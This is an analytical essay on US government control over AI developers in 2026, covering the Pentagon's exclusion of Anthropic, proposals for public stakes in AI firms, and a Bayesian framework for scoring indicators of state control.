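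Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

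Anyone who read the January order had seven weeks' notice that the Pentagon would no longer accept Anthropic's terms. But nothing in the order suggested that the Pentagon would do more to punish a refusal than buy from someone else.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
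|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by two votes to one, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Its stated concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the company showed that it could not access a model after the Pentagon installed it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model, and it relied on a lack of "trust" in the company. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business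 with Anthropic. She did not accept a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the appeals court interpreted the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The definition uses verbs such as "sabotage" and "manipulate". The majority held that "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

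Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk simply by being able and willing to enforce a contractual limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable. The ruling's most important consequence for state control is that it allows officials to exclude an American company for terms it stated openly.

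Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to order contractors to stop buying Anthropic's products for unrelated work.

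The appeals court upheld only the exclusion under the 2018 law, although headlines such as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) could suggest that the whole February ban survived. Justice Department lawyers had told the California court that even under the other designation, contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

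By September 11 the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors, Vincent (2026) reported that month. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

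The panel's ruling in Anthropic's case will probably stand, because appeals courts refuse nearly all requests for a rehearing by the full court, though this case has a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence without a count of the similar requests that the court refused.

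If Hegseth's January order stands, it may matter more than the designation. It applies to every company that sells AI to the Pentagon, and those companies now know what could happen to them if they refuse. But a later defence secretary could withdraw it, and a company that does not need military contracts can ignore it.

### Proposals for public ownership

As of June 6, 2026, the government was reportedly discussing a stake in OpenAI but had not settled the details (Chen, 2026, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*). By June 22, Trump was looking into investments in AI companies more generally, which he presented as a way to make the American people rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

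That summer, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far larger plan, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would in effect impose a tax payable in stock. According to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026), the bill would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" company, from AI developers to chipmakers, and use the proceeds for annual payments to every American. OpenAI's proposal followed a few weeks later. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their equity.

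The size of the government's stake matters less than the rights attached to its shares. With half the votes, the government could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, but with 5 percent it could block almost nothing unless its shares carried special rights like those at U.S. Steel.

The government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel is the closest precedent, but the government could not easily repeat it with AI laboratories. It paid for the stake with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won under the 2022 CHIPS Act but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme for making secure chips. AI laboratories had no unpaid grants on that scale. To own part of them, the government would need money from Congress, a new law such as Sanders's, or a gift such as the one Altman proposed.

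The Intel deal also happened quickly. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. On August 14 the press reported talks about a stake, and on August 22 the two sides announced the agreement. A deal with OpenAI on the same schedule would have come in mid-June. In November Wu was still comparing ways the government might own part of the industry, and no purchase was publicly known by early December.

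The best argument for public ownership is that AI may make a few companies extremely rich while many workers lose income, and shares would give everyone a part of the gains. But a government that owned 5 percent of each leading developer would profit from regulating them lightly and protecting them against new competitors. An independent fund with non-voting shares would make it harder for politicians to interfere in the companies, but the government would still profit from their success.

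Supporters also hope ownership would improve oversight. This argument is weaker, because a regulator can demand information or stop a dangerous release without owning any shares. Ownership would also give officials a say in ordinary business decisions, but it isn't clear that they would make those decisions better than the present owners.

### Talk and costly action

Talking about taking over AI companies commits people to almost nothing, so an observer should ask whether they would have said the same things if no takeover were coming. Sanders has long favoured public ownership and would probably have introduced his bill whatever the administration intended. Altman had reasons to offer shares even if he expected no takeover, since giving away a small stake could win goodwill in Washington and his plan would have made OpenAI's rivals give up just as much. Trump's remarks are slightly better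 evidence of a coming takeover, because his administration had already taken a stake in Intel.

Actions that require effort or sacrifice from the government are usually better evidence, but they can indicate less state control rather than more. Moving classified work off Claude took effort and deprived the armed forces of a model that Hegseth had praised. It also weakened the Pentagon's hold on Anthropic, because a customer that has left can no longer threaten to cancel its contract.

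The table uses illustrative probabilities to estimate how much the events of 2026 should change the odds of lasting state control. Lasting state control here means that by the end of 2028 the US government has lasting power over the decisions of all the leading AI developers, beyond the terms any customer might set.

| Evidence | If state control is coming | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
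| Trump and Altman discuss government stakes | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Sanders introduces his bill | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| The Pentagon threatens and then excludes Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| No known stake, government director or compulsory order by December | 72% | 90% | 0.8 |

Trump's remarks and Altman's offer share a row because they were part of the same conversation. The ultimatum, the designation and the presidential ban also count once because they came from a single dispute.

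Earlier American takeovers of private companies suggest about a 20 percent chance that government control lasts once imposed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage companies that have been in government conservatorship for 18 years, would raise that figure, while the many seizures of the Second World War would lower it. If the chance of the government taking control at all is one in three, which is a guess, the prior probability of lasting control is about 7 percent, or odds of 1 to 14. The four ratios multiply to 2.4, which raises the probability to about 15 percent. An observer who thinks the Pentagon dispute was only a quarrel with one disliked company would set its ratio to 1 and get about 8 percent.

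### Indicators of state control

The last indicator in this table would lower the odds of state control, and the others would raise them.

| Indicator | Source | Threshold | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rights or board seats | Stock-market filings and shareholder agreements | The government gains votes, a veto or a director at a leading developer | A temporary rescue of a failing company |
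| Compulsory orders | Company statements and court records | An order makes a developer supply a model or drop a limit on its use | Routine priority for a defence delivery |
| Government staff inside companies | Contracts, job notices and testimony | Officials at two developers have a right to see unreleased models | Technicians helping an agency install software |
| Classified research duties | Job advertisements and security rules | Staff need clearances to work on a developer's commercial models | Clearances for a defence contract |
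| State-run development project | Budget requests and Energy Department contracts | Congress funds a general-purpose frontier model under government management | A supercomputer for scientists |
| Exclusion of a second developer | Court records and notices to contractors | The Pentagon excludes another American developer for refusing its terms | A genuine security fault |
| Contract that keeps a developer's limits | Contract records | The Pentagon agrees not to use a model for something the law allows | Terms that only repeat existing law |

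Government voting rights or a government director at an AI company would be the strongest sign of coming state control. If the chance of either within a year is 30 percent when state control is coming and 2 percent when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 15, and seeing one would raise the probability of state control from 15 to about 72 percent. But this indicator would come late, because a government director at one company is already a small instance of state control. A request to Congress for money to buy shares, or a Treasury contract with bankers to value a laboratory, would come earlier.

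Some thresholds have to be high because the government and the AI companies already work closely together. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on contract records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Such lawsuits take time, so contract records will often confirm a change only after it has happened. Job advertisements are quicker to check, and a developer that needed staff with security clearances for its ordinary products would have trouble hiring them in secret.

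The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 compulsory priority orders a year under the Defense Production Act, so one for an AI company's ordinary services would mean little. But an order to remove a usage limit would carry out the threat Hegseth made in February.

Trump launched the Energy Department's Genesis Mission in November 2025 to give scientists better AI tools for research, so it does not count as a state-run project under this threshold. It would count if Congress paid for the department to train a general-purpose model to compete with the private laboratories.

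The contract indicator requires reading the exact wording of agreements. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and Amodei reportedly told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". A real concession would forbid something the law would otherwise allow, such as a use of Claude that Anthropic had tried to rule out.

Informal pressure could escape every indicator in the table. Officials might persuade a company to appoint a director they trust or abandon a project, and neither side would have to announce it. Observers can still look for unexplained decisions that cost a company money, such as turning away a large foreign customer. One such decision could have many causes, but several developers making the same one within a few weeks would be hard to explain without an official request.

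## One scored set of indicators for all three changes

The lists for access control, licensing and state control together contain 21 indicators, and one decision in Washington can set off several. If officials cut off a second developer for refusing to submit a model, an observer with three separate lists might record the same act three times. With a joint set, the observer asks one question about all three changes and counts each event once.

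### Three hypotheses for the end of 2028

Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a similar exercise that the CIA's Office of Political Research ran on the Middle East in the mid-1970s. Analysts assigned probabilities to four possibilities for the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack, an Israeli attack, or an Egyptian decision to disavow its disengagement agreement. The four probabilities had to add up to 100 percent, so an analyst could not raise one without lowering another.

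For AI, three hypotheses cover the possibilities on December 31, 2028:

- **Consolidation:** at least one of the three changes has passed the test of consolidation and has no expiry date.
- **Case-by-case intervention:** none has passed, but during 2028 officials restricted, delayed or compelled at least one American developer, and the developer, a court or an official has confirmed it.
- **Retreat:** neither has happened.

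A rule in force on December 31, 2028 could be gone by February, because a new president takes office on January 20, 2029. Observers should therefore ask the same question again for the end of 2029.

Part of the prior comes from the historical count, in which two of seven earlier controls lasted. That count covers only controls already in force. On June 1, 2026, before the first order against a model, an observer also had to estimate the chance that the government would act at all. Two in three is a reasonable guess, given how much Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. Multiplying the two fractions gives 19 percent, or roughly 20, for consolidation. Case-by-case intervention might then get 50 percent and retreat 30 percent. Only the two-in-seven figure comes from data. The other probabilities here, and all the likelihoods and costs below, are illustrations.

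### Several estimators and one list

In the CIA exercise, each analyst sent a coordinator the items of evidence they thought relevant. The coordinator merged these into one list without the contributors' names, and each analyst then rated every item alone. The office kept a separate running estimate for each analyst and charted the range. In early studies, it put names on these trend lines, and a few analysts shaded their ratings to get the result they wanted. The office mostly solved this problem by moving the names to a separate chart, where analysts could record their hunches.

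The agency had tried a similar method in September 1969, when some officers expected the Soviet Union to attack China within the month. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk gives the opening estimates of six senior analysts: 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 percent. Before the trial, nobody could say why they differed so much. The ratings showed, for example, that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking had no bearing on war, while another saw it as a strong sign of peace. Fisk valued the method mainly as a way to keep a record of such judgments.

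Anyone copying this for AI policy should recruit at least three estimators and fix each indicator's wording, source and deadline before looking for it. The joint list below merges many of the 21 indicators. Each percentage is the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 if the hypothesis is true.

| Indicator | Source | Consolidation | Case by case | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency publishes a general rule on who may use models or which models need approval | Federal Register | 50% | 10% | 2% |
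| The House or Senate passes a bill that requires approval or lets officials block a launch | Congressional records | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Officials restrict, delay or exclude a developer other than Anthropic and OpenAI | Company statements and court records | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| The government gains votes, a veto or a director at a leading developer | Stock-market filings | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| A developer launches a model as capable as Mythos without review, and six months pass without a penalty | Company statements and public tests | 10% | 30% | 70% |
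| A court rules, or officials concede, that a letter cannot restrict access to a model | Court records and agency notices | 5% | 15% | 40% |

Action against a third developer would nearly rule out retreat, but it would be weak evidence that a lasting rule was coming, because it is only one and a half times as likely under consolidation as under case-by-case intervention. The published rule would be stronger evidence because it is five times as likely under consolidation. No entry in such a table should be zero, because if an event happened that a hypothesis had rated impossible, the probability of that hypothesis would fall to zero and no later evidence could raise it.

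### The update by hand

Four events of June and July 2026 seem to point towards consolidation: the export order against Anthropic, the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's promise to work with officials on releases, and press reports that officials were choosing the first users of new models. Suppose each is three times as likely if consolidation is coming as if it isn't.

A prior of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. If the four events are independent, the observer multiplies those odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 and gets 81 to 4, or about 95 percent. If the observer instead treats them as one cluster with a single ratio of 4, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50 percent.

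The events are better described as a cluster because they share a cause. Officials were worried about models that could find and exploit software flaws, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dealt with both companies within two weeks. Anthropic made its promise while trying to get the order lifted. The July reports probably describe arrangements that came out of the same talks. Anyone who knew about the export order should have half-expected the rest, whether or not a lasting regime was coming.

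The exact rule is to rate each event on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened:

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B given A × ratio for C given A and B, and so on

The order might keep its ratio of 3. Given the order, the GPT-5.6 request might have a ratio of 1.2, Anthropic's promise 1.1, and the July reports, which added almost nothing, 1. The product is about 4.

Schweitzer saw it as an advantage that the calculations moved away from 50–50 faster and further than the analysts' own opinions. He may have been right, since people often revise their opinions too little. But counting related reports as separate evidence would also have moved the calculations faster and further, and his readers could not have told which was the cause.

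To decide whether two events belong in the same group, an estimator can imagine learning of one and ask whether the other would still be a surprise under each hypothesis. Events usually belong together when the same officials acted on the same worry, or when one event was a response to another. Fisk gives the example of two analysts who describe the same event differently, one as a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions and the other as a war-related contact between the two governments. When their lists are merged, the event should appear only once. Schweitzer asked any analyst who thought two items overlapped to rate only one.

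*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and marks which ones would cause or worsen others. Observers could also draw this kind of grid for the indicators of government control before any of them appears. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would sit outside the June cluster, since it began in February over contract terms. The grid should still link the two, because officials already angry with a company may be quicker to issue an order against it.

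The ratio of 4 also compresses two rivals into one. Separating them gives this calculation:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of the June–July cluster | Prior × chance | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 50% |
| Case-by-case intervention | 50% | 26% | 0.13 | 41% |
| Retreat | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 9% |

The 26 percent is the easiest number to dispute, because this summer's events could easily have happened under a government that intervened case by case, with no plan for a lasting rule. Someone who puts the chance of these events under such a government at 60 percent gets 33 percent for consolidation instead of 50. This is a disagreement about what officials are doing, and the table shows which number it affects.

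### Counting reversals

On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew its order. Suppose that, after issuing such an order, officials withdraw it this quickly in 30 percent of cases where consolidation is coming, 60 percent where they are intervening case by case, and 90 percent where they will retreat. The withdrawal then moves the probabilities of consolidation, case-by-case intervention and retreat from 50, 41 and 9 percent to about 31, 51 and 18 percent. Leaving it out would have repeated the KGB's mistake of keeping a list of indicators that could only confirm a threat.

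Other apparent reversals deserve less weight. The public launch of GPT-5.6 in July ended a delay, but a temporary delay would end under every hypothesis. Officials can also drop one instrument and keep the policy. The joint list therefore counts a concession that they lack the power to carry out the policy, because that is much harder to take back than a single order.

The joint estimate can be checked against the separate probabilities of lasting change by the end of 2028, which are 25 percent for access control, 20 percent for licensing and 15 percent for state control. The chance of at least one change must lie between the largest of these, 25 percent, and their sum, 60 percent. The 31 percent estimate falls within that range. The estimator who used 60 percent for the cluster ends at 19 percent after the withdrawal, which is below the range, and would have to lower the estimate for access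 control or reconsider the joint one.

### When nothing appears

Schweitzer's analysts worried that they received news of events but rarely of things staying the same. When it seemed necessary, they added an item to the list for how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur and be seen. Fisk does the same with a single fact. In his example, an analyst who expected the Soviet Union to call up reserves before any attack might lower the odds of war because it had not done so.

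The words "and be seen" matter a lot for the government's voluntary testing framework. Suppose observers spend six months looking for a clause that penalises developers for refusing review and find none.

chance of finding nothing = 1 − (chance that the clause exists × chance that outsiders would learn of it)

Suppose the clause exists in 60 percent of cases where consolidation is coming and in 10 percent of the others. If agencies published their frameworks, outsiders would learn of an existing clause perhaps 90 percent of the time. They would then find nothing in 46 percent of the cases where consolidation is coming and 91 percent of the others, so finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of consolidation from 31 percent to about 19 percent. If outsiders would learn of the clause only 20 percent of the time, those figures would be 88 and 98 percent, and the estimate would fall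 only to about 29 percent.

The right figure for the actual framework is probably somewhere between the two. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, its readers or when companies would start using it. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported leaked details after a White House meeting with large technology companies. But Stan noted that officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. The people who know the terms mostly have a business reason to maintain good relations with officials. If the chance of a leak is 50 percent, silence would lower the estimate from 31 to 25 percent.

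Estimators should revisit that chance when circumstances change. Committees of the new Congress can subpoena documents, so finding no penalty clause after they have read the framework would be much stronger evidence that none exists than finding none now. Estimators should not count each month without a discovery as a new observation, because a clause that is well hidden in January will probably still be hidden in February.

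Schweitzer noted that when a question has a fixed end date, the passage of time can itself be evidence. For example, if no agency has begun to draft a rule by the summer of 2028, the rule is unlikely to cover every company and survive a court challenge by December. For questions about the next 30 days, his office had to move the window forward instead, each time dropping old evidence and recalculating from the starting probabilities.

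### Scoring the set

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced it for forecasts of rain (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). The usual modern version, in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

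N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large.

The question about 2028 will produce only one outcome, but the joint list can be scored sooner because it implies a forecast for every indicator. With probabilities of 31, 51 and 18 percent for the three hypotheses, the chance of a published rule by the end of 2027 is 0.31 × 50 + 0.51 × 10 + 0.18 × 2, or about 21 percent. Suppose that by then officials have acted against a third developer and nothing else on the list has happened:

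| Indicator | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | 21% | 0 | 0.044 |
| Bill passes one chamber | 21% | 0 | 0.044 |
| Action against a third developer | 40% | 1 | 0.360 |
| Government votes, veto or director | 7% | 0 | 0.005 |
| Launch without review | 31% | 0 | 0.096 |
| Court ruling or concession | 16% | 0 | 0.026 |

The errors add up to 0.575, and dividing by six gives a Brier score of 0.096. Someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25. A forecaster who knew in advance that one of the six events would happen, and gave each a 17 percent chance, would set a tougher benchmark of 0.139. Brier made the same kind of comparison with ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale, against 0.42 for a forecaster who knew it would rain on three of the ten occasions and said 30 percent each time.

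Forecasters do best by this measure when they state what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 31 percent chance can expect a score of 0.214 by saying 31 percent, 0.25 by saying 50 percent, and 0.31 by saying it won't happen. Averaging several people's estimates also helps. The six opening estimates of 1969 had an average Brier score of 0.19, since no attack came, but the average of the six estimates, 37.5 percent, would have scored 0.14.

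A good or bad score on six events can still be luck, and the Brier score doesn't reflect how a forecast's value differs between readers. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* gives an example in which European forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2 percent of occasions, were only 6 percent better than the base rate by the Brier score. Yet people who could protect themselves cheaply could gain up to about 60 percent of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

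Observers should also keep a record of alarms. Suppose an alarm starts when the estimate for consolidation rises above 40 percent. Consolidation with no alarm beforehand is a miss, and an alarm with no consolidation by the end of 2028 is a false alarm. Observers should measure lead time from the start of the last unbroken alarm to the day the lasting rule takes effect. If an alarm starts in March 2027, lapses in May and returns in October, and the rule takes effect in January 2028, the lead time is three months, not ten. The joint question can yield at most one miss or false alarm by 2028, so observers should keep the same record for each of the three changes and for other governments.

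### Two readers with different triggers

An alarm at 40 percent makes scoring easy but suits few readers. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth paying for when the event's probability p is greater than C/L, because doing nothing costs p × L on average. Richardson cites estimates of C/L of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so people using the same forecast should act at different probabilities.

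| | Start-up built on an American model | Foreign government considering its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Plan for approval delays and nationality checks | Fund a national model |
| Cost | $200,000 | $400 million |
| Loss it would prevent | $4 million | $800 million |
| Trigger | 5% | 50% |
| Decision at 31% | Act | Wait |

The start-up should prepare whether consolidation has a 19 or a 50 percent chance, because it loses little if the new regime never comes. The argument over the June cluster therefore matters mainly to the government, which would waste a very large sum by preparing for a regime that never came. But the government might need years to build a model, so it cannot simply wait for the chance to reach 50 percent. A smaller step, such as paying $20 million to reserve computing capacity, could be worth taking at 31 percent if it would prevent more than about $65 million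 of the loss.

The publisher of a warning has losses of its own. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) gives separate loss tables for a weather forecaster and a typical user. The British Met Office's existing rule gave fewer high-level warnings than the rule derived for the user, which suggests that it may not suit people who are anxious to avoid losses. But a publisher can also warn too often. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) found that the best threshold for a warning is above C/L when false alarms make people less likely to comply. Publishing the probability itself avoids choosing one threshold for everybody, although readers then have to work out their own C/L.

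### Other proposals for monitoring AI governance

Researchers have proposed several ways to watch AI governance, but most were designed to detect something other than a shift in government policy.

| Proposal | What it covers | Thresholds | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cairo Review | Four triggers for state control | None in numbers | None |
| Mehta | Risk building up inside AI laboratories | Three formulas with provisional weights | Exercises planned |
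| Barnett | Governments losing the ability to restrain AI | None in numbers | None |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Who can stop a dangerous system | Four required parts of an answer | None on AI laboratories |
| CSET | Relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley | Precise forecasting questions | Live forecasts |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) is the closest in subject. It predicts that Washington will move from visibility into laboratories, through conditional permission, to working inside them. It names four triggers that could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a development that regulators discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Because these triggers are causes of the shift, they could give more lead time than a published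 rule. But the list has no dates or thresholds, so almost any year in AI could supply an example of each trigger, and nobody could show afterwards that the list had failed.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from banking rules that require riskier banks to hold more capital. One measure multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach. Another counts the hours experts spend attacking the model, weighted by their access, so an hour through a public interface might count for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals. A third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Riskier models would automatically face tighter controls. A sharp rise in these measures might make government action more likely, but officials would first have to collect them. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot.

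*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laboratories publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. It also calls for a named person, a date, a number and a tested power to stop the system. Applying this standard would improve most lists of policy indicators. The paper studies fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts, but nobody has yet shown that publishing this information changes what a laboratory does.

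The closest precedent comes from CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the Foretell forecasts. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* describes how CSET broke a large question, the future of relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, into parts that people could forecast. The team surveyed 17 people with a professional interest in the subject (Foretell's *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*). It settled on two measures of the relationship, six factors that would shape it and 19 items to forecast (Foretell's *Issue Campaigns*). It then opened the questions to the crowd on its forecasting platform to help settle the experts' disagreements.

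An early analysis of 16 resolved questions on Foretell suggested that crowds might be good at predicting when a statistic would depart from its trend. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and accurate forecasts on individual questions do not show that those questions together give the right answer to the larger question.

### Hindsight and people who know they are being watched

The joint list was written after the events used to illustrate it. Anyone choosing indicators in December 2026 already knows that officials used a letter, that OpenAI waited and that the order lasted 18 days. Hindsight is a bigger problem for the likelihoods for the June cluster, because an author can pick a grouping and a ratio that produce whatever answer now seems sensible. The move from 95 to 50 percent is therefore no evidence that the method works.

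A fair test can only use events that happen after the list is final. The estimators should give a dated copy to someone outside the group and treat any later change as a new version with its own score. Even then, two years in which none of the changes happens might make their estimates look better than they are. In the 1969 trial, the Bayesian estimates for five of the six analysts stayed below their intuitive ones, and no war came. A method that pushed estimates down for bad reasons would have done equally well. Schweitzer admitted that his office had only predicted non-events, and that nobody could judge the method's predictive value until one of the attacks happened.

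People may also change their behaviour once they know what observers count. If observers count published rules, officials can make requests by telephone instead. If observers count launch delays, companies can hide a delay by announcing the launch only after the government has finished testing. An indicator is harder to evade if it tracks a step that a government or company must take to get what it wants. For example, a government has to tell a company that it is being fined, and a company has to release a new model to get customers for it.

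Sources can disappear too. The Cairo Review notes that the Commerce Department took down a page announcing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI shortly after publishing it. Someone who checked every Friday might have missed it. Observers should save a dated copy of each page at every check and record a vanished source as "cannot be observed". Recording it as "did not happen" would let officials lower the estimate by deleting a page.
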